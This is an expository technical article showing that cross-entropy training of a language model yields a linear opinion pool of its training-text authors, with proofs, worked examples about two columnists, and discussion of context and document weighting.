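# Maximum-likelihood language model training as linear opinion pooling of authors

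## Authors, next-token prediction and opinion pools

A language model is a computer system that predicts how a text continues. Developers build the large ones by feeding a neural network an enormous amount of text by many people and adjusting the network until it predicts that text well. These people disagree with one another, so two columnists who had both typed "The ruling was" might continue with different words. Training somehow merges these differences into the model's single set of probabilities for what comes next.

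Statisticians and philosophers have long studied opinion pooling, the problem of merging several people's probabilities into one set. The simplest solution is a weighted average, called the linear opinion pool. Standard language model training pushes the model towards such an average, taken over the authors of the training text. This connection is useful because researchers in both fields have worked out in some detail what linear pooling does well and badly.

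### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by assigning a probability to every candidate. The preceding text is the *context*, written $x$. The model actually works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but a German title they tokenize has 12 words and 27 tokens. The model's output is a *next-token distribution*, a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, that sum to one.

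In their example the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Once "all" is in place, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. So the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, write it with the chain rule of probability:

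$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=P(w_1)\,P(w_2\mid w_1)\cdots P(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

The analysis can proceed one token at a time because the next-token distributions for all contexts together determine the probability of every possible text.

### Maximum likelihood, cross-entropy and KL divergence

*Maximum likelihood* means choosing the model that makes the training text most probable. For a model that predicts each word from only the previous one, this can be done by counting. Jurafsky and Martin use a corpus of 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant information system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times, so the maximum-likelihood probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. These counts don't record who said each sentence. If one user nearly always began "i want" and another nearly always began "i need", the estimate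 would reflect only their combined total.

A neural network cannot keep such a table for long contexts, most of which occur once or never, but the network has the same target. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) gives the example of "The United", which appears many times in a corpus with different tokens after it. A fully converged model should give each of those tokens a probability equal to the fraction of times it follows "The United" in the whole corpus.

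Developers work with logarithms because a product of thousands of probabilities is too small to handle. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* defines the loss at each position as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token that had probability 0.5 and 2.30 for a token that had probability 0.1. The average of these losses is the *cross-entropy*, and training adjusts the network to lower it. Making a product as large as possible also makes the sum of its logarithms as large as possible, so maximizing likelihood is equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy. Heintz (2026) derives this equivalence in lecture slides.

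Suppose now that the next token really follows a distribution $P$ while the model predicts with $Q$. The expected cost per token is

$$H(P,Q)=-\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y)$$

Some of this cost is unavoidable. Even a perfect model, with $Q=P$, pays $H(P,P)$, because the text itself is uncertain. The *KL divergence* is the extra cost on top of that:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=H(P,Q)-H(P,P)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

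KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unavoidable part of the loss does not depend on the model, so minimising KL divergence from the text to the model also gives the maximum-likelihood model. The course slides *Information Theory for Machine Learning* state this explicitly.

Suppose two words are equally likely after some context, so $P=(0.5, 0.5)$, but an overconfident model predicts $Q=(0.9, 0.1)$. The cross-entropy is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.204. A perfect model would have a cross-entropy of 0.693, so the KL divergence is 0.511. If the text instead follows (0.9, 0.1) and the model predicts (0.5, 0.5), the cross-entropy is 0.693, of which 0.325 is unavoidable, so the KL divergence is 0.368.

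The two numbers differ, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The first case is worse because the model has nearly ruled out a word that appears half the time. Maximum-likelihood training always puts the text first and the model second, and reversing that order would merge authors differently.

### An author as a probability distribution

The *author distribution* $P_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that author $i$, having written $x$, continues with the token $y$.

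Treating people this way has precedents. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) describes a model in which each author has their own distribution over words. To produce each word of a co-written document, the model picks a co-author uniformly at random and draws a word from that person's distribution. The document's expected word frequencies are therefore an equal-weight average of its co-authors' distributions, though the model ignores context. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, is closer to the present case. It represents a language model's writing style as a mixture of the styles of the authors in its training data, with one component per author or, if that is too fine, per demographic group.

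*Authorship clustering using multi-headed recurrent neural networks* (2016) starts from the hypothesis that a language model built from one author's work will predict that author's other texts better than a model built from someone else's. If that holds, the idea of an author's distribution $P_i$ has some empirical content, because $P_i$ refers to something stable across the author's texts.

An author distribution is still an idealisation. Nobody has a probability in mind for every word in the vocabulary, and the distribution is at best a summary of how someone would write if the same context came up repeatedly. Most contexts longer than a few words never recur, so these frequencies are hypothetical.

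An author distribution is not a set of beliefs. Someone who follows "The ruling was" with "fair" 80% of the time is not necessarily 80% confident that the ruling was fair. They may be certain of it and use other words the rest of the time. Text may also not reflect the writer's own views, as when a lawyer argues for a client or a novelist writes dialogue for a murderer. Even sincere text records only a little of what people think. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that people mostly express a preference by naming their first choice, and seldom say how they would rank the rest.

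Authors also change, so a fixed $P_i$ describes an author at only one point in time. Some of the recent change comes from language models. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), each author's style distribution becomes, at every step, a weighted average of the author's previous style and a term that depends on the model the author writes with.

This affects what anyone can conclude from the algebra, especially about whether to believe the pooled numbers, but not the algebra itself, which requires only numbers that sum to one.

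### The pooling problem

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, introduce the problem with a panel of three climate experts. The experts put the probability that the world will warm by over 1°C within two decades at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the panel has to report a single figure to the government. If the experts agreed, the panel could report their shared number. If they disagree even mildly, it needs a *pooling rule*, a function that takes one probability distribution from each member and returns one for the group.

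The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(y)=w_1P_1(y)+\dots+w_nP_n(y)$$

The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. Dietrich and List trace this rule to Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". Stone considered a group that must make a decision together and agrees on how good each outcome would be, but disagrees about the probabilities. Stone proposed averaging the probabilities and then making the decision that looks best under the averaged probabilities. Equal weights would make the procedure democratic.

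The *logarithmic pool* uses the weighted geometric average instead, and then rescales:

$$P_{\text{log}}(y)=c\,P_1(y)^{w_1}\cdots P_n(y)^{w_n}$$

The constant $c$ makes the results sum to one. This rule requires every member to give every outcome a probability above zero. If any member with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, that outcome's pooled probability is also zero. If this happens for every outcome, no value of $c$ can make the results sum to one.

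On the climate panel, the linear and logarithmic pools both give 0.5 with equal weights. Elkin and Pettigrew's survey *Opinion Pooling* (2024) begins with a panel of three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. The linear pool gives 50% and the logarithmic pool 49%. The difference between the rules is easier to see when there are more than two outcomes and people disagree sharply.

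When opinion pooling is applied to text, the experts are authors and the outcomes are possible next tokens. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also applies pooling rules to neural networks, but it pools hypothetical agents inside the network rather than the people who wrote the training text.

### Two authors and a ruling

Authors A and B both write about the courts. After "The ruling was", each continues with one of three words, which for simplicity count as one token each. A usually writes "fair", B usually writes "unfair", and both write "expected" 18% of the time. The last two columns show the two authors' probabilities pooled with equal weights.

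| Next token | Author A | Author B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| unfair | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| expected | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The entries in the linear column are simple averages, such as (0.80 + 0.02)/2 = 0.41. The entries in the logarithmic column are geometric averages rescaled to sum to 1. The geometric average of 0.80 and 0.02 is about 0.1265, and that of 0.18 and 0.18 is 0.18. The three averages, 0.1265, 0.1265 and 0.18, sum to 0.433, and dividing each by that total gives 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42.

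The linear pool keeps both authors' favourite words likely, and "expected" keeps the probability they both give it. Under the logarithmic pool, "expected" becomes the most likely word, although neither author favours it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) attributes the difference to how the rules treat low probabilities. Each author gives the other's favourite word a probability of only 0.02, which lowers a geometric average much more than an arithmetic one.

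Most of the literature uses the *axiomatic method* to compare pooling rules. Theorists write down requirements, or axioms, that a good rule should meet, and then prove which rules meet them. One axiom is that if all members hold the same distribution, the group should hold it too. Both pools meet this axiom, as do many other rules, so it doesn't show on its own which of the two is better. Adding a second axiom can narrow the choice to one family of rules, and linear pooling has a well-known characterisation of this kind. Adding too many can leave no rule that meets them all, in which case, as Dietrich and List put it, at least one axiom has to be relaxed.

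The purpose of the pool determines which axioms seem reasonable. Dietrich and List distinguish procedural grounds, on which the pooled distribution should represent the members fairly, from epistemic grounds, on which it should reflect the evidence or track the truth. When some members are more competent than others, equal weights may still be fair, but a group that wants to be right should give the more competent members more weight. Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones, even with such unequal weights.

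The linear column is a good description of how A and B write. Someone who collected equal numbers of their sentences beginning "The ruling was" would find close to those frequencies. But the column may not be informative about the ruling itself, because A's and B's numbers were never degrees of belief.

A language model's pooling rule follows from its loss function, and nobody chose it. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, proved that the distribution that minimises cross-entropy on a mixture of text sources is a weighted average of the distributions that would minimise it on each source alone. The same argument works with authors in place of sources. Nobody chose to weight authors equally either, and Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries produce a disproportionate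 share of training data.

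## Why cross-entropy training leads to a weighted average of authors

Suppose a context $x$, such as "The ruling was", occurs at many places in the training text, and let $w_i$ be the share of those places that author $i$ wrote. The model receives the context but not the author's name, so it has to use a single distribution $Q$ at all of these places. The $Q$ with the lowest average loss is the linear pool of the authors' distributions with weights $w_i$.

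### The proof for one context

Where author $i$ is writing, the next token follows $P_i$, and the expected loss is the cross-entropy $H(P_i,Q)$. Averaging over the authors gives

$$L(Q)=\sum_i w_i\,H(P_i,Q)=-\sum_i w_i\sum_y P_i(y)\log Q(y)$$

The factor $\log Q(y)$ is the same whoever is writing, so the terms can be collected token by token:

$$L(Q)=-\sum_y\Big(\sum_i w_iP_i(y)\Big)\log Q(y)=H(\bar P,Q),\qquad \bar P=\sum_i w_iP_i$$

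The bracketed term is the linear pool, written $\bar P$ from here on. The loss on text by many authors therefore equals the loss on text by one imaginary author who writes according to the pool. The loss in this context depends on the authors only through their average. Two columnists who both wrote "fair" 41% of the time, "unfair" 41% and "expected" 18% would have the same effect on the model as A and B, who almost never choose the same adjective.

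It remains to show that $H(\bar P,Q)$ is smallest when $Q=\bar P$. This is Gibbs' inequality, and it follows from the fact that $\ln t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$. Setting $t=Q(y)/\bar P(y)$ and summing over the tokens that have positive probability under the pool gives

$$H(\bar P,\bar P)-H(\bar P,Q)=\sum_y\bar P(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{\bar P(y)}\le\sum_y\big(Q(y)-\bar P(y)\big)\le 0$$

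The last sum cannot be positive, because the pool's probabilities over these tokens add up to one and the model's add up to at most one. If the model gives one of these tokens zero probability, its loss is infinite, so it cannot be a minimiser. Equality requires $Q(y)=\bar P(y)$ for every token, so the pool is the only minimiser.

The same calculation shows which way training moves the model. A neural network gives each token a score, or *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. With natural logarithms, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the logit of token $y$ is $Q(y)-\bar P(y)$. Suppose the model writes exactly like author A, and A and B have equal weight. The derivative is 0.80 − 0.41 = 0.39 for "fair", −0.39 for "unfair" and zero for "expected", so a training step lowers the logit of "fair",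 raises that of "unfair" and leaves that of "expected" unchanged. The derivatives are all zero only when the model's probabilities equal the pool's. If the logits for this context could move freely, this point would minimize the expected loss, because the loss is a convex function of them.

### The part of the loss that training can remove

At the optimum the model still predicts each author worse than a model of that author alone would. To see by how much, split the logarithm in the KL divergence at the pool:

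$$\log\frac{P_i(y)}{Q(y)}=\log\frac{P_i(y)}{\bar P(y)}+\log\frac{\bar P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Multiply by $w_iP_i(y)$ and sum over tokens and authors. In the last term the authors' distributions again add up to the pool, which leaves

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,\bar P)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar P\,\|\,Q)$$

*Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) gives this equation under its usual name, the compensation identity. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) uses it for distributions on any measurable space, so it is not limited to finite vocabularies.

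The left side is the average extra loss compared with a model given the author's identity and using that author's distribution. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $Q$, so training can only reduce the second, which is zero when $Q$ equals the pool. This proves the result a second way and shows that the second term is exactly the loss added by using any other $Q$.

The fixed term measures how much the authors disagree. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their distributions, in the general form that allows several distributions and unequal weights. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) shows that it equals the entropy of the pool minus the weighted average entropy of its members, where the entropy of $P$ is the unavoidable loss $H(P,P)$. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) also describes it as the expected KL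 divergence from an author's distribution to the pool, when the author is drawn at random according to the weights.

If all authors write alike, the term is zero. It is largest when no two authors use the same token, and it then equals the entropy of the weights. For two authors with equal weight, the maximum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. The term is also the average reduction in cross-entropy from knowing the author, so only information about who is writing could remove it. A byline at the top of the article would supply that information, but it would also change the context and therefore the weights.

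Adding back the authors' own unpredictability splits the whole loss into three parts:

$$L(Q)=\sum_i w_iH(P_i,P_i)+\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,\bar P)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar P\,\|\,Q)$$

### The two columnists again

With equal weights, the pool of A's (0.80, 0.02, 0.18) and B's (0.02, 0.80, 0.18) is (0.41, 0.41, 0.18). A model that outputs the pool has an average loss of 1.040 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Of this, 0.565 comes from the columnists' own variability and 0.474 from their disagreement; the two don't add up exactly because of rounding. The word "expected" contributes nothing to the disagreement because both columnists use it equally often.

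Other predictions do worse, and the excess is exactly their KL divergence from the pool:

| Model's prediction | fair | unfair | expected | Excess over the pool | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.040 |
| All three equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.059 | 1.099 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.127 | 1.167 |
| Author A's distribution | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.964 | 2.004 |

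The logarithmic pool has a higher cross-entropy than even a model that treats the three words as equally likely. It assigns a probability of 0.42 to a word that appears 18% of the time, and this mismatch raises its cross-entropy, however sensible the compromise may be on other grounds. Copying A is far worse, because it assigns a probability of only 0.02 to B's favourite word, which appears 41% of the time.

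If A writes three quarters of the sentences, the pool becomes (0.605, 0.215, 0.18), since 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.605 and 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.215. The disagreement term falls to 0.378 because a lopsided mixture is easier to predict. The extra loss falls from 0.474 to 0.176 on A's sentences but rises from 0.474 to 0.983 on B's. Training minimises the average loss over all sentences, without limiting the loss for the author who wrote less.

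### Earlier statements of the result

The mathematics predates large language models. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* treats merging expert opinions as a decision problem and scores a pooled distribution based on the KL divergence between it and each expert's distribution. The linear pool is optimal for one direction of the divergence and the logarithmic pool for the other. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states both results for two equally weighted distributions and credits them to Amari (2007). *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* also derives both rules from KL divergence.

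In this literature whoever designs the pool chooses the direction of the divergence. Maximum-likelihood training fixes the direction that leads to the linear pool.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) applies the result to language models in an advertising auction. Several advertisers each have a language model that writes their kind of advertisement, and each bids for influence over one shared text. The auctioneer needs a rule for merging the models' next-token distributions according to the bids $b_i$. To find one, Dütting and colleagues suppose that each advertiser's model $f_i$ was trained on that advertiser's own dataset, and that a new model is then trained on all the datasets pooled together, weighted by the bids.

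Their Proposition 4.1 describes the new model without any retraining. It is the function $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_x\mu(x)\sum_i b_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_i(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big)$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the frequency of context $x$. The proof expands the divergences, as above, and finds that this sum and the loss on the combined data differ only by a constant factor and terms that do not involve $f$. Lemma 4.2 then takes one token position and applies Gibbs' inequality. The minimiser gives token $t$ the probability

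$$q(t)=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,p_i(t)}{\sum_i b_i}$$

with $p_i$ the distribution that advertiser $i$'s model outputs. This is the linear pool, with bids in place of authors' shares.

Dütting and colleagues use retraining on everyone's data as a thought experiment to justify a low-compute way of merging finished models. Developers of ordinary language models actually train on everyone's data, and the separate model for each author is hypothetical. The algebra is the same in both cases, and Belenki and colleagues' 2025 theorem about mixtures of data sources is another version of it.

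Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study whether a model trained on the games of many chess players can play better than any of them. In their formal setting, a position comes up at random, one of $k$ experts chosen uniformly at random supplies the move, and the learner is by definition the function that minimises cross-entropy on the resulting data. They show in one line that this function equals the plain average of the experts, appealing to "standard properties of the cross-entropy loss". They acknowledge that the setting is idealised, with infinite data and a learner free to pick any function.

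A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), relaxes two of these conditions by letting the experts' weights depend on the input and restricting the learner to a fixed class of functions. The learner is the function in that class with the lowest average cross-entropy to the mixture. This function equals the mixture only if the class contains the mixture.

### What the proof assumes

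Extending this result from a single context to a trained network requires unlimited data, a network that can output the pool in every context, and training that finds the minimum loss. For the author weights to be the same in every context, the authors must also all write in the same contexts.

The proof assumes unlimited data, because the $P_i$ are true distributions and a training set contains only samples from them. The exact minimiser of the training loss matches the frequencies in the sample. For a context that occurs once, it assigns probability 1 to the token that followed. A single author would then have all the weight in the pool for that context, and the model would predict new text badly.

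Papers differ somewhat on how common such contexts are. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, builds a theory on contexts that recur with different continuations, such as "She is excellent at her role as a", and calls the case where every context has a single continuation "essentially improbable". But *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) counts contexts in batches of FineWeb, a collection of web text, and finds nearly all of them unique in batches of up to a few million tokens. Both can be right, since a whole corpus is much larger than a batch and short contexts recur far more often than long ones. For long contexts, though, the network has to infer the average over authors from similar contexts instead of counting continuations, and the proof does not show how well it will do so.

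Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that matched its training distribution over whole texts exactly would make no errors if that distribution contained none, but that matching it would take "prohibitively large training data". They also give a lower bound on the errors this shortage of data causes for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

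The proof assumes that the network can output the pool. The training loss is a sum over contexts, and the proof minimises each term separately. A network cannot do exactly that, because it uses the same parameters for every context. Dütting and colleagues write their training problem as a search over network weights, but their proof takes each $f_i$ to be the unconstrained minimiser.

*Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) shows that a model with $k$ parameters and a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens can match arbitrary next-token distributions exactly in at most $k/(\omega-1)$ contexts. With 100 billion parameters and 100,000 tokens, that is about a million contexts, far fewer than a large corpus contains. This limit is for arbitrary distributions, whereas real distributions in similar contexts resemble one another, and a network can exploit the resemblance.

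The network's last layer also restricts which distributions the model can produce. It computes each logit as the dot product of a vector that summarises the context and a fixed vector for the token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if these vectors have too few dimensions, the model's distribution differs from the true one in at least one context.

Pools of people who disagree are a natural place for this to happen. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose vectors form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, the logits of "king" and "woman" must have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man", and therefore

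$$Q(\text{king})\,Q(\text{woman})=Q(\text{queen})\,Q(\text{man})$$

Suppose one author always continues a sentence with "king" and another always with "woman". Their equal-weight pool gives each of these words probability 0.5 and gives "man" and "queen" zero. If the four word vectors form a parallelogram, no context vector can produce this distribution. The lowest-loss distribution the layer can produce gives each word 0.25, so half the probability goes to words that neither author uses. The effect is milder in practice because real vectors form parallelograms only roughly and have many more dimensions.

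Some theoretical work is also encouraging. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) treats the network's inability to fit the data as a separate error term and controls that term using approximation theorems for transformers, the standard architecture of language models.

**Shared contexts.** The proof for a single context doesn't assume that authors share the same distribution of contexts, because $w_i$ is author $i$'s share of the occurrences of that context. Dütting and colleagues want the same weights in every context, so their Proposition 4.1 requires every dataset to contain every context equally often. Zhang and colleagues likewise give all experts the same distribution of positions. They concede that this is unrealistic in chess after about move 15, when most positions have never occurred before.

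Dütting and colleagues merged two prompted copies of a Google model at every token with fixed weights. One copy advertised the fictitious Beta Resort and the other the fictitious Gamma Hotel. With nearly equal bids, the linear pool mixed up the names and produced advertisements for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel". A model trained on the two companies' advertisements should rarely do this, because nearly every sentence in which "Gamma" has just appeared would come from the Gamma Hotel's copywriter, who would then have nearly all the weight for the next word. Authors' weights in real text shift with context in this way.

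### The optimum and the training run

Training therefore "converges" to the linear pool only in the sense that the pool minimizes the expected loss. No theorem shows that a given training run of a large language model reaches that minimum.

Gradient descent could in principle settle somewhere other than the pool, partly because the loss is convex in the logits of one context but not in the parameters of a deep network. The available convergence theorems cover much simpler cases. Thrampoulidis trains only the last layer and holds the context vectors fixed. When those vectors meet certain conditions, gradient descent drives the difference between the logits of any two tokens that follow a context to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, as matching the pool requires. Even then, the model never matches the pool exactly if some tokens never follow the context, because a softmax cannot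 output exactly zero. Those tokens always keep a little probability, and the parameters grow without limit as training reduces it.

Huang's *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction* (2024) proves fast convergence for a one-layer transformer trained with a two-stage procedure designed for the purpose. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves that gradient descent reaches a global minimum if the step size and starting parameters satisfy certain conditions. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that another one-layer transformer converges on a simplified classification task, but its loss stays above zero because the network cannot represent its target exactly. Commercial models have dozens of layers, and developers stop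 training them when the budget runs out.

A weaker property may be easier to achieve. Kalai and colleagues consider all the texts whose probability under a model exceeds some threshold, and compare their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training distribution. They argue that the gap between the two totals should be small after ordinary training. They also point out that a small gap falls far short of matching the pool, since a model that assigns every possible text the same probability has no gap.

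## How much weight each author gets

An author's weight changes with the context, as in the hotel advertisements. It depends on how much each author writes and how often the context appears in each author's writing.

### The weight after a given context

Let $s_i$ be author $i$'s *token share*, the fraction of all training tokens that author $i$ wrote. Let $c_i(x)$ be the fraction of positions in author $i$'s own text at which the context is $x$. At a fraction $s_i\,c_i(x)$ of all training positions, author $i$ is writing and the context is $x$. Dividing by the total for all authors gives the *context weight*:

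$$w_i(x)=\frac{s_i\,c_i(x)}{\sum_j s_j\,c_j(x)}$$

By the earlier proof, the prediction with the lowest expected loss after $x$ is the linear pool with these weights:

$$Q(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,P_i(y\mid x)$$

Belenki and colleagues state this as their Proposition 3.1, with sources of text such as Wikipedia in place of authors. In their notation, the weight of source $i$ after $x$ is proportional to $\lambda_i D_i(x)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the source's mixture proportion and $D_i(x)$ is the frequency of $x$ in that source.

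Suppose author A wrote 75% of the tokens and author B wrote 25%, but "The ruling was" appears nine times as often per token in B's writing as in A's. The weights are in the ratio 0.75 × 1 to 0.25 × 9, or 0.75 to 2.25, so A's weight is 0.25 and B's is 0.75. Pooling the columnists' distributions from before with these weights gives 0.215 for "fair", 0.605 for "unfair" and 0.18 for "expected". B's most likely word, "unfair", is almost three times as likely as A's, "fair", although A wrote three times as much text.

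The formula is an instance of Bayes' rule. The token share is the prior probability that author $i$ wrote the token at a randomly chosen position, the context is the evidence, and the context weight is the posterior probability. An optimal model therefore makes the same predictions as a forecaster who works out how likely each author is to have written the passage and averages their distributions using those probabilities as weights. This holds even if the model contains nothing like a list of authors.

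Belenki and colleagues also consider a special case in which each source uses all of its contexts equally often. If author $i$ writes in $K_i$ contexts, then $c_i(x)=1/K_i$ for each of them, and the weight is proportional to $s_i/K_i$. A specialist who spreads the same number of tokens over a tenth as many contexts has ten times the weight in each. They describe the weights in this case as independent of the context, but this is true only among contexts that all the sources use, because a source has zero weight in any context it doesn't use.

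Weights also change as a text goes on. If the context is everything since the beginning of the document, then a context $x$ followed by a token $y$ becomes a new context $xy$, and author $i$ reaches it with frequency $c_i(x)\,P_i(y\mid x)$. Each new token therefore multiplies an author's weight by the probability that author gave it, before rescaling:

$$w_i(xy)\propto w_i(x)\,P_i(y\mid x)$$

If A and B have equal weight after "The ruling was" and the next word is "fair", A's weight rises to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.02), or 0.976. If the next word is "expected", the weights stay equal, because both columnists use it equally often. A single word that one author uses far more often than the other can give that author most of the weight for the rest of the sentence. Long contexts contain many such words, so an author's weight late in a document may have little to do with their token share.

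Gururangan (2024), in *Data-Centric Methods for Decentralizing Large Language Models*, built a network that uses the same rule explicitly. The network contains experts, each trained on one domain, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit posts. It computes the posterior probability of each domain given the words so far and mixes the experts in those proportions. Its prediction is not exactly a linear pool, because it mixes the experts' internal outputs instead of their next-token probabilities. In one example from a collection of papers about COVID-19, the medical and news experts had the highest probabilities. Belenki and colleagues average separately trained models with the same weights in every context. They suggest that weights depending on the preceding text might give better estimates, but they did not pursue this because fixed weights are simpler and need less computation.

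### The average over all positions

Context weights can be far from token shares in any one context, but their average over the training text equals the token share exactly. The context $x$ occurs at a fraction $c(x)=\sum_j s_j\,c_j(x)$ of all positions, which is also the denominator of the context weight. The two cancel:

$$\sum_x c(x)\,w_i(x)=\sum_x s_i\,c_i(x)=s_i$$

The last step holds because every position in author $i$'s text has some context, so the frequencies $c_i(x)$ sum to one over all contexts $x$. The pool is token-weighted in exactly this sense.

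Suppose A wrote 75% of the tokens and B wrote the rest, and the context "The ruling was" occurs at 1% of A's positions and 9% of B's, which is unrealistically often. This context then takes up 3% of all positions, and A's weight there is 0.25. At the other 97% of positions, A's average weight is 0.765. B therefore has much more weight than its token share in this context and slightly less on average elsewhere. A's overall average weight is 0.03 × 0.25 + 0.97 × 0.765, or about 0.75, which matches its token share.

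The average is over positions in the training text, but users' prompts have a different distribution. If most users ask about court rulings, B has most of the weight in the predictions they see, even though B's average over the training text is still 25%. Estimating how much an author affects the model's output therefore requires knowing which contexts come up in use, not just the author's token share.

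### Tokens and documents

Suppose author A writes 10 documents of 1,000 tokens each and author B writes 100 documents of 100 tokens each, counting the marker that ends each document. Each has written 10,000 tokens, so their token shares are equal, but their weights differ at almost every position.

The first token of a document has no earlier text to serve as context. The usual solution, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes, is to put a special beginning-of-document token before it. B wrote 100 of the corpus's 110 documents, so B's weight right after that marker is 10/11, or about 0.91. B's average weight stays at 10/11 through the 100th token, because all 110 documents are at least that long. By token 500 only A's documents remain, and A has all the weight.

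This agrees with the averaging result. The first 100 tokens of each document make up 11,000 positions in total, and B's weight there averages 10/11, which sums to 10,000. B has no weight at the other 9,000 positions, so B's average weight over all 20,000 positions in the corpus is one half.

The distribution over whole texts has different weights from the average over tokens. Let $d_i$ be author $i$'s *document share*, here 10/11 for B, and let $P_i(x)$ be the probability that a document by author $i$ begins with $x$. The optimal next-token prediction is then

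$$Q(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_i d_i\,P_i(xy)}{\sum_i d_i\,P_i(x)}$$

A program that generates a whole text multiplies one such fraction for every token. The numerator of each fraction is the denominator of the next, so everything cancels except the last numerator, and a complete text $z$ has probability

$$Q(z)=\sum_i d_i\,P_i(z)$$

This is again a linear pool, but over whole texts, with document shares as weights. Ten out of eleven texts that an optimal model generates without a prompt would look like B's. But the texts in A's style would be ten times as long, so half of all generated tokens would look like A's. The pool therefore gives A and B equal weight by tokens but not by texts.

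Real corpora also have this gap between share of tokens and share of documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of language models whose developers published the composition of the training data. In the main training mix, academic PDFs account for 13.6% of the tokens but about 2% of the documents (83.8 million out of 3.87 billion), because they average about 9,600 tokens, against roughly 1,400 for a web page. If the developers trained on whole documents, an optimal model with an empty prompt would write an academic paper about one time in fifty.

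An average paper is too long for the 8,192-token window that Olmo 3 used in this stage of training, and developers generally split long documents. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) joins all documents into one stream, with an end-of-text token after each, and cuts the stream every 1,024 tokens regardless of where documents begin. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar procedure for the Pythia models, with 2,048-token windows.

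Fixed-length windows restore token weighting at the start of a window, because a cut is equally likely to fall anywhere in the stream. If windows are 50 tokens long, A's 10 documents give 200 windows and B's 100 documents also give 200, so the two authors get equal weight in the distribution over windows. Document weighting still applies wherever the context marks the start of a new document, such as just after an end-of-text token in the middle of a window. The 1,024-token limit in Belenki and colleagues' work is an intermediate case, because it splits only documents longer than the limit.

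Other packing methods keep more of the document structure. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) arranges documents so that window edges split fewer of them and more contexts begin where a document does. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) joins and splits documents into windows of 16,000 tokens but leaves the first token of each new document out of the loss. Training therefore never sets the authors' weights for that token, and B's advantage in short documents first affects the model at the second token.

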